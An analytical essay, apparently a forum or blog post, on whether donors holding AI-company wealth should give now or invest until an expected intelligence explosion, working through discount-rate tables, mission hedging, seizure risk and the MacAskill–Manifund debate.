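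| Yearly growth of beneficiaries' consumption | How many times richer they are after five years | Good done by each later dollar | Good done by the whole $4.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

If a donor waits five years and the beneficiaries get richer as fast as investors do, the donor has almost five times as much money to give but does only 5% more good than by giving immediately. If the beneficiaries get richer faster than investors, perhaps because they are catching up, giving immediately would have done more good.

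Adding an extinction risk of 2% a year raises the return to 33%, so the dollar grows to about $5.20. But there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to receive it, so on average it does exactly as much good as it would without the risk. With θ at 2, the return rises to 61% and the dollar grows to $21. That does only $1.05 worth of good for people who share fully in the boom, compared with almost $16 worth for people whose consumption grows by 3%.

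The case for waiting is strongest if the AI boom makes investors rich but does little for the people the donor wants to help. Farmers in a poor country who own no shares could easily be in this position, at least for a few years. But cheap AI medical care and teaching might reach them quickly, and governments might share some of the gains with them.

In normal times, the incomes of the world's poorest people have grown more slowly than investments in shares. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares a real return of about 5.2% a year on global shares over the last 125 years with income growth of 2.62% a year for the world's poorest tenth over the last 35. With θ at 1, waiting gains about 2.6% a year. According to the discussion below the post, GiveWell sometimes uses a θ of 1.59. At that value, the good done by a dollar falls by about 4.2% a year, so a 1% yearly chance of losing the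 money is enough to cancel the gain from waiting.

The cancellation also depends on the donor earning the Ramsey return. If real rates rose by only about half a point for each point of growth, as in Chow and colleagues' bond data, 30% growth would bring a return of about 17%. A dollar would become $2.34 after five years, but the recipients would be 4.5 times richer, so it would do only about half as much good as a dollar given today. A donor who thinks extinction is more likely than investors do also has to subtract the difference from the return, because the market rate doesn't compensate for it.

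If the return is too low to justify waiting, a donor might even borrow to give more now, an option MacAskill raises in *When should an effective altruist donate*. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could do this cheaply if markets are underestimating AI. Suppose a donor borrows $1 for five years at a real rate of 3%, and the beneficiaries become 4.5 times richer in that time. The donor repays $1.16, but by then that money would do only as much good as 26 cents does today. If the boom doesn't come, however, the donor has to repay the loan with money that could still have done a lot of good.

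### Aims other than consumption

The table measures the good a dollar does by how much it adds to people's consumption. This works fairly well for cash transfers. For health programmes, and even more for preventing a catastrophe, a donor needs a separate estimate of how the value of a dollar changes.

At a 2013 event with Hanson, Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell said that childhood vaccination was the best bargain in the 1960s, but that about 80% of children now got vaccines and the rest were very hard to reach. The cost of saving a life could keep rising. Suppose it is $5,000 today and would be $7.5 million if poor countries became as rich as the United States is now. If that took a century, the cost would rise by 7.6% a year, and a foundation earning 7% would save fewer lives by waiting.

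Better opportunities can also appear. According to a reply in the discussion of *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, GiveWell had three charities in 2015 that it considered 5 to 10 times as effective as cash transfers. By 2018 it had seven that it considered 5 to 15 times as effective.

Christiano came to think that learning was a much better reason to wait than interest. In *The best reason to give later*, he argues that researchers have rigorously assessed only a small fraction of the ways to do good, so the best known option should keep improving. If the best option ten years from now did ten times as much good per dollar, the good a dollar does would grow by 26% a year. That would match the tenfold return MacAskill and Davidson hope for. But donors don't learn much just by waiting, so Christiano wouldn't delay grants for research or experiments that help donors choose better.

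Money for preventing an AI catastrophe may have a deadline. Suppose each year of delay halves the good that a dollar of safety research does, because researchers have less time to use the results. At a return of 31%, a dollar invested for five years would then do only about as much good as 15 cents given today. MacAskill and Davidson instead expect money to be especially useful during the intelligence explosion, when donors can pay AIs to do research. We cannot tell which view is right from the Ramsey rule or bond prices.

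The choice also depends on how long a grant's effects last. A reader commenting on *Phil Trammell*, a forum post about the interview, writes that a grant can compete with compound interest if it permanently lowers the risk of extinction, because it then protects every later year, but not if it lowers the risk only briefly.

Some grants are investments. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* points out that the argument for patience is about having more resources later, which isn't always the same as keeping money in a fund. Trammell agrees that fundraising can count as investing, as long as the new donors are patient too. If the new donors spend everything the following year, the patient donor has only delayed the spending by a year.

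Founders Pledge, which runs the patient fund described earlier, advises donors who see AI as urgent to split their money between that fund and another that makes grants now.

### Having money when it is most useful

Both the return and the usefulness of money depend on what happens with AI, so multiplying one average by the other can give the wrong answer. If the return is the factor by which the money grows, then

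expected good = average return × average usefulness + covariance

The covariance is positive if the investment tends to do well in the futures where money is most useful, and negative if it tends to do badly in them.

Suppose a boom has a 50% chance, and that $1 of AI shares will be worth $8 if it comes and $1 if it doesn't. The average is $4.50. The table shows how much good the investment does on average, compared with $1 given today:

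| Good done by a dollar in a boom | Good done by a dollar without a boom | Average return × average usefulness | Covariance | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | +1.75 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1.75 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | −1.75 | 0.5 |

Choosing investments with this in mind is called mission-correlated investing. *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) gives the example of a foundation that exists only to prevent dangerous climate change. The foundation might buy shares in fossil fuel companies, because it would then have the most money in the futures where people burn the most fuel. A donor worried about fast AI progress could buy AI shares for the same reason.

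The benefit is probably modest for most donors. *When to diversify?* treats the covariance as an extra yearly return, equal to the investment's volatility times the volatility of money's usefulness times the correlation between them. With volatilities of 25% and 15% and a correlation of 0.3, the extra return is about 1.1% a year. The post suggests that a donor focused on AI risk might reasonably hold about 20% of their portfolio in AI shares for this purpose, a much smaller share than Anthropic's founders hold.

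Even a correlation of 0.3 may be hard to achieve. Between 2008 and 2021, the correlation with yearly progress on AI benchmarks was only 0.17 for the shares of chip companies and 0.15 for the S&P 500. AI companies now make up a larger part of the market, so the correlation could be higher today, but their share prices still move for many reasons unrelated to AI progress.

The last row of the table shows the main danger for a donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe. If AI shares rise eightfold only after powerful AI has arrived, and it is then too late to make the AI safe, the donor's gains are useless. The average return is 4.5, but the investment does only half as much good as giving the dollar immediately. A donor can avoid some of this loss by selling gradually as the shares rise.

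AI shares might also crash when donors need money most. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* makes this argument about effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. EA donors increasingly own AI shares, so they will be rich if AI goes smoothly and poor if it goes badly. The post also considers the reply that a crash would most likely mean AI was less powerful than expected, so AI safety would need less money.

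That reply seems stronger to me than the post suggests. A dangerous AI system could be very profitable until the moment it causes serious harm, so share prices might stay high while safety work is most urgent. But if an accident or a war over chips caused the crash, donors would lose their money just when they had good reason to spend it.

Donors with broader aims face a more ordinary version of the same problem, because many who support the same causes hold the same shares, so their wealth rises and falls together. *When to diversify?* gives the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 destroyed a large part of the wealth that people in effective altruism had planned to give away. The post therefore recommends that most donors in the movement own less of what the others own.

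### Could the recipients invest the money themselves?

Even when returns are high, a donor could give the money away now and let the recipients invest it. Suppose a foundation gives $10 billion to poor families, who put all of it into a global share fund that earns 7% a year. After a century they would have $8.7 trillion, the same amount the foundation would have had if it had invested the money itself. If the families would rather buy food or medicine today, they presumably know better than the foundation what they need.

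This objection is correct, by their own standards, for people who can invest at the market return. Someone who saves a little already considers $1 today about as good as $1 plus interest next year, so the foundation doesn't help them by waiting. In the example where beneficiaries share fully in the boom, the 5% gain exists only because the donor ignores their impatience.

Trammell thinks donors should ignore recipients' impatience. People discount their own future welfare and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so a donor who wants to do the best for everyone has to be more patient than the recipients. In the comments under *Phil Trammell*, he accepts that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if it is morally acceptable to care less about people just because they live later. The same is true if our duties to future generations are weak enough. Someone can also agree with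 him about ethics and still object to a foundation overruling poor people about their own money.

The objection is weaker when the beneficiaries don't share in the growth. In the first row of the earlier table, waiting multiplies the good by 4.1 because the donor can earn 31% and the beneficiaries can't, or don't realise that they could. But the donor could give them the shares instead of cash and let them decide when to sell. This might achieve most of the gain without delaying help to people who need the money now.

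Hanson's argument applies only to help that people could buy for themselves if they had the money. No family can buy its own protection from a pandemic or a dangerous AI system, so the question of who should invest the money hardly arises for grants that fund such protection.

### Seizure and changing values

Interest rates compensate investors for the risk of extinction because extinction threatens every lender. They don't compensate a foundation for the risk that a government takes its money or that its future trustees spend it on something else, so the donor has to subtract those risks in full from the return.

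If a fund has a 2% chance of being lost each year, it has a 90% chance of surviving five years and a 13% chance of surviving a century. This risk hardly matters to a donor who gains 28% a year because the beneficiaries don't share in the boom. But if they share in it fully, the risk turns a 5% gain over five years into an expected loss of about 5%.

We don't have good data on how quickly charities abandon their aims. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had no statistics, partly because founders rarely stated their aims clearly. He mentions ScotsCare, a London charity about 400 years old that still serves its original purpose of helping poor Scots in the city. We can't tell whether its founders cared about Scots in particular or just saw helping them as the most urgent need of their time. If the founders would have wanted to help someone else today, the charity has kept too closely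 to its original purpose.

A fund may also become more tempting to seize as it grows. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Trammell, suggests splitting it up. Trammell adds that a larger fund could spend more on protecting itself, for instance by hiring legal scholars. These defences might work against a greedy trustee, but probably not against a government that wants to tax or nationalise AI companies.

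Such a government would most likely act during a boom. In the first row of the table on AI shares, losing half the shares in a boom would cut the expected good from 6.25 to 3.25. In the last row, the loss would change nothing because the money is useless in a boom.

The donor's own values can change too, and this may be the largest risk over a few years. Someone who intends to give away $1 billion in 2031 may by then have a family, new friends and other plans for the money. Putting the shares into a foundation or donor-advised fund now removes most of that risk and lets the money grow, but the donor could still change their mind about which causes to support.

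## Should holders of AI wealth wait for the intelligence explosion?

MacAskill thinks a large donor might give away only 5% of their charitable budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund, which saw a draft of his argument. Manifund would give away 30–50%. For one of Anthropic's seven founders, whose pledge was worth about $16 billion at the offer price, 5% is $800 million and 30–50% is about $5–8 billion.

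For such a founder, the 5% is about $270 million a year. MacAskill puts today's good opportunities at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year", which could roughly absorb one such donor's giving. If everyone followed MacAskill's figure, the $400 billion that Berger expects from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors would supply $20 billion by the end of 2029. Under Manifund's figure, it would supply $120–200 billion by the same date.

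Berger told the Asterisk audience that these donors might plausibly spend 10% a year, or $40 billion, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends. At that rate, they would reach the bottom of Manifund's range in three years. Reich replied that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, even after very public efforts to get them to give more. Over three years they would give 3–4.5%, so donors who have never heard of MacAskill's argument could end up close to his 5% out of habit.

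### What money could buy during the explosion

According to Forethought's summary of his July conversation with Davidson, MacAskill thinks most of the money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when donors can buy work that isn't available today. He therefore doesn't treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending.

A charity that employed 50 researchers at $200,000 a year each would need 5,000 to use $1 billion a year, and a small field doesn't have that many qualified people. Funders already compete for staff, and Sharp, in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, advises those with new AI wealth to help train more. If an AI system could do a researcher's job for $20,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 50,000 such systems, and they could all start on the same day. If the $1 billion had meanwhile grown to $10 billion, it would pay for 500,000,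 a hundred times the number of human researchers the donor could have paid for at the start.

MacAskill and Davidson would have these AI researchers work on subjects that companies neglect, including defence against biological weapons, computer security, interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) and fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. They also worry that only a small elite will be able to afford superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor could help to prevent this.

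A hundredfold increase in research is worth less if rivals can increase their research too. Malaria vaccine research has no such rival, but AI companies can hire the same cheap researchers to make their systems more powerful, so safety work that has to keep up with those systems may make no progress relative to them.

Manifund has a more basic objection, at least to grants for AI alignment. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund answers that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. The donor would have to trust the system before the research had shown whether it deserved trust. The objection seems right for the part of alignment research that comes before trustworthy AI, but it doesn't apply to most other causes, or to AI researchers whose work people can still check.

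MacAskill also allows for more exceptions than a reader might infer from the 5%. He divides a donor's options into ordinary grants, investment, and spending now to be able to give more, faster and better at the crucial time, and thinks the last will often look best. He accepts that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that the whole argument might fail if donors can learn to give well only by trying things in the real world, one after another. A school meals trial that follows children for three years would take just as long even if an AI could read all the existing research in an afternoon.

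In October, MacAskill returned to the subject with his colleague Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). They discuss how money might be spent even after superintelligence exists, and suggest that wealthy donors let other people direct much of their giving. In the July conversation, MacAskill and Davidson had mentioned doing this irrevocably, through independent foundations bound by a constitution.

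### Other donors hold the same shares

Manifund argues mainly from the earlier example, in which a donor's share of funding falls from half to about 1% because other donors, who also own AI shares, start giving a trillion dollars a year.

The trillion-dollar figure is probably too high. It is based on AI donors giving $100 billion a year at first, which is a quarter of Berger's $400 billion and the top of Reich's range. Anthropic's rising value has added to the total since July. Its Public Benefit Fund alone, which is to receive 5% of the company's shares, could be worth about $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). But AI donors will support many causes, and a donor's share of the funding in a field is diluted only by the money that goes to that field.

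The rule that good follows a donor's share of funding is also quite specific. For a small donor, it means that when a field's funding grows tenfold, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good. Let θ measure how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the field's total funding grows, so that Manifund's rule corresponds to a θ of 1. The table keeps the starting point of Manifund's example, in which the donor and everyone else each give $1 billion today. It compares the good done by giving $10 billion later with the good done by giving $1 billion now:

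| Fall in the value of an extra dollar when funding grows tenfold | Others later give $40 billion | Others later give $400 billion | Others later give $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 44% (θ = 0.25) | 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 68% (θ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% (θ = 1) | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The middle column is Berger's $40 billion a year multiplied by ten, or $400 billion. The $40 billion column assumes that only a tenth of that $400 billion reaches the donor's field. Waiting does more good if θ is below about 0.35 when other donors give a trillion dollars, or below about 0.67 when they give $40 billion.

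Giving now beats waiting in every cell of the bottom row, so if Manifund's rule is right, its case for giving now doesn't depend on the trillion-dollar figure. But the rule fits small fields much better than large ones.

In a large field, the rule can even favour waiting. Americans give around $600 billion a year to charity, so someone who gave $1 billion today to the same broad mix of causes would supply about 0.17% of the total. If that giving stayed the same and AI donors added another $1 trillion, a $10 billion gift to the same mix later would supply about 0.6%.

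The argument also depends on when the other donors arrive. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) reports that MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* in November that the money from Anthropic's listing would come "in a staggered way over the next year". If all these donors are giving by 2028, a donor who could supply 1% of a field's money that year could still supply about 1% in 2031, because everyone's stock will have grown together. So the arrival of new money is a strong reason to give in 2026 or 2027, but no reason to prefer 2028 to 2031.

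*we need unhobbled donors*, a post from May 2026, expects the wave of new funding to arrive slowly and unevenly instead. A donor's share would then keep falling for longer, which would extend the advantage of giving early. The post urges individual donors and small grantmakers to fund neglected projects before the largest funders get going. Most holders of Anthropic shares can't do that, because their own money makes up the wave and many of them can't yet sell their shares.

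### Would higher returns change the answer?

A commenter on Manifund's reply doubts that investments with outsized returns are so easy to find. If they were, the commenter writes, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should instead start a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Manifund answers that investors who took AI seriously could have beaten the S&P 500 over the last couple of years with obvious choices such as Nvidia. The commenter owns AI shares too, but objects to treating their future returns as known.

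The objection is fair, since past gains don't show that today's price is too low. The upper end of MacAskill and Davidson's range is also hard to reach with the shares that the largest donors own. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion on the day it listed. A hundredfold gain would make it worth $175 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. This could happen only if the world economy becomes much larger or Anthropic comes to own a very large part of it.

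How much this matters depends on θ. Treat all the donors in a field as one group that gives some of its money before 2030 and invests the rest, which grows by a factor R. Let k be the good an extra dollar would do in the later period compared with now, if the field spent the same total in both. If the group gives away a share s of its wealth W now, an extra dollar today does good in proportion to (sW)^(−θ). If the group keeps that dollar, it becomes R dollars, each of which does good in proportion to k × ((1 − s)WR)^(−θ). The group does the most good when these two uses of the dollar are equally valuable, which gives

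s = 1 / (1 + (kR)^(1/θ) / R)

When θ is 1, R cancels and the formula becomes s = 1 / (1 + k). Investing may give the group ten times as much money, but each dollar then does a tenth as much good, so the return doesn't affect how much to give now.

| Good an extra dollar does later, at equal funding (k) | Share to give now if θ = 0.5 and money doubles | Share to give now if θ = 0.5 and money grows tenfold | Share to give now if θ = 1, at any return |
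|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 62% | 80% |
| 1 | 33% | 9% | 50% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 19 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 5% |

Under Manifund's rule, its 30–50% is correct if the later period matters between one and 2.3 times as much as the present. MacAskill's 5% is correct only if the later period matters 19 times as much. People who accept this rule could agree about every share price until 2030 and still disagree about the 5%, because they could differ on how much the later period matters.

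When θ is 0.5, the share to give now depends heavily on expected returns. If both periods are equally important, the group should give away a third of its money now if it expects the rest to double, but only 9% if it expects a tenfold gain. With a tenfold gain, k would need to be only about 1.4 to justify MacAskill's 5%.

Cheap AI researchers don't automatically raise k. With θ at 1, a field that can hire ten times as many researchers for the same money gets a tenth as much from each, so the two effects cancel. The stronger part of MacAskill's argument is about organisations today. If they can't usefully hire anyone else this year, another billion dollars does almost nothing now, whatever the formula gives for a field that can expand smoothly.

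The formula describes what donors should do as a group, but no single donor controls the group. Suppose θ and k are both 1, so the group should give away half its money now, but the other donors give away only 5%. Money is then so much scarcer now than later that one more dollar does 19 times as much good if given now as if invested. If the others were already giving half, it would make no difference when this donor gave. So a donor who expects the rest to follow MacAskill's advice, or Reich's 1–1.5% a year, has a good reason to give now instead.

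This may also explain why waiting makes less sense for small donors. A donor with $50,000 can give it all to the best project available today and the project will still need more money, while the OpenAI Foundation would run out of such projects almost immediately. Jeff Kaufman, who describes his family's giving in a post read on the EA Forum Podcast (2026), is giving now because money spent today can prepare organisations to use the coming donations better, and because he thinks money can do the most to influence how transformative AI turns out if it is spent before the technology arrives.

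Donors who all own the same shares could also lose most of their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reports that Claude's estimate was 10%, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety, also depend heavily on AI investments. If the group had given away 5% of its $400 billion before an 80% fall in value, its remaining $380 billion would shrink to $76 billion. If it had given away half, it would have $40 billion left, but charities would already have received $200 billion.

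### Will the outcome still be open?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks k is close to zero. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Manifund's reply, he argues that by the time the money has multiplied, AI will have killed us, we will have lost control in some other way, or things will be going well. If things are going well, other people will have plenty of money for the remaining problems, and the best chances to influence the outcome will be gone. He would spend quickly, though he accepts some hedging across possible futures and doesn't object to people saving for themselves.

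MacAskill's case for waiting depends on a period that this argument leaves out, when AI workers are already cheap and the outcome is still open. Suppose there is a 40% chance that this period will last long enough for donors to use it, and that money saved for later is otherwise useless. If an extra dollar would do five times as much good in that period as now, k is 2 on average, and if θ is 1, the group should give away a third of its money now. To justify giving away only 5% now, an extra dollar would have to do almost 50 times as much good in that period as now.

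Even a year or two might be too short for the largest donors. A foundation that wanted to spend $300 billion in two years would have to give away more than $400 million a day, almost 20 times as fast as the Gates Foundation does. MacAskill expects AI workers to make this possible. Manifund doubts that people can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones. It names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who has done so, but offers no evidence that her grants did less good because she increased her giving so quickly.

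Mowshowitz adds that buying AI shares may speed up the technology the donor is worried about. This is most plausible when the donor buys new shares that an AI company is selling to raise money. Someone who keeps shares they already own gives the company no new money, although selling a large stake might make later fundraising slightly more expensive for the company.

Donors who agree about all of this can still have different goals. Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the forum, thinks MacAskill and Mowshowitz differ partly because MacAskill expects the futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in value. Someone who believes this worries relatively less about extinction and more about a mediocre future.

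Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and has a 20% chance, and humanity would otherwise end up with a typical future. The table shows how much value a donor adds, on average, by moving one percentage point of probability:

| Value of a typical future | Chance of extinction falls from 20% to 19% | Chance of the best future, if humanity survives, rises from 0% to 1% |
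|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

If a typical future is almost as good as the best one, preventing extinction matters about 11 times as much as aiming for the best future. If a typical future is worth only a twentieth as much as the best one, aiming for the best future matters about 15 times as much as preventing extinction. Carol N suggests that ways to influence the long-term future may also become clearer during the intelligence explosion, which would make waiting more attractive to people who think a typical future is worth that little.

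That last step is the weakest, because a small group could seize power, or one set of values could become permanent, before a donor had spent anything. MacAskill's own paper with Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, lists both dangers among the challenges that AI will bring. It also discusses which challenges people can leave to aligned superintelligence, which ones arise early, and which opportunities disappear early. A donor who fears a mediocre future can therefore have reasons as urgent as Mowshowitz's for spending now.

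Elections are an example of an opportunity that expires, since money that becomes available in 2029 can't help anyone win in 2028. Manifund expects people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections and probably much more on those of 2028, and thinks it would be extremely valuable to have wise leaders in office during the intelligence explosion. But American charities aren't allowed to take part in election campaigns, so the founders could pay for this only with money they hadn't yet put into a foundation or donor-advised fund. The $20 billion is also a total, which doesn't show how much good another billion would do.

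Some work has to start early because it takes years. Denkenberger, another commenter on the forum, gives the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will become much higher shortly before AGI, so people should finish these preparations well in advance. Waiting for a tenfold investment return would not help if a factory took four years to build and the crisis came in three.

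*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an early formal model that combines these considerations, concludes that donors should probably spend more now, yet in all of its results the heaviest spending begins after the date at which AGI is most likely to arrive. That can make sense if donors' money grows quickly. If AGI is most likely to arrive in 2030 and becomes 10% less likely to arrive in each later year, donors whose money grows by 20% a year can still gain by saving some of it in case AGI comes late. A commenter found the result so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it counted against the model.

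Manifund and MacAskill agree most closely about building organisations. Manifund argues that an ordinary grant today often serves the same purpose as the preparatory spending MacAskill favours, because new organisations need years to decide what to do, build trust and learn from their mistakes. If an organisation that spends $5 million a year can double its budget each year without its work getting worse, it would need six years to reach $320 million, so a donor who wants it to be that large in 2032 has to start funding its growth now. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, a 2026 forum post, reports that some grantmakers are spending more this year to make the later jump in funding less abrupt.
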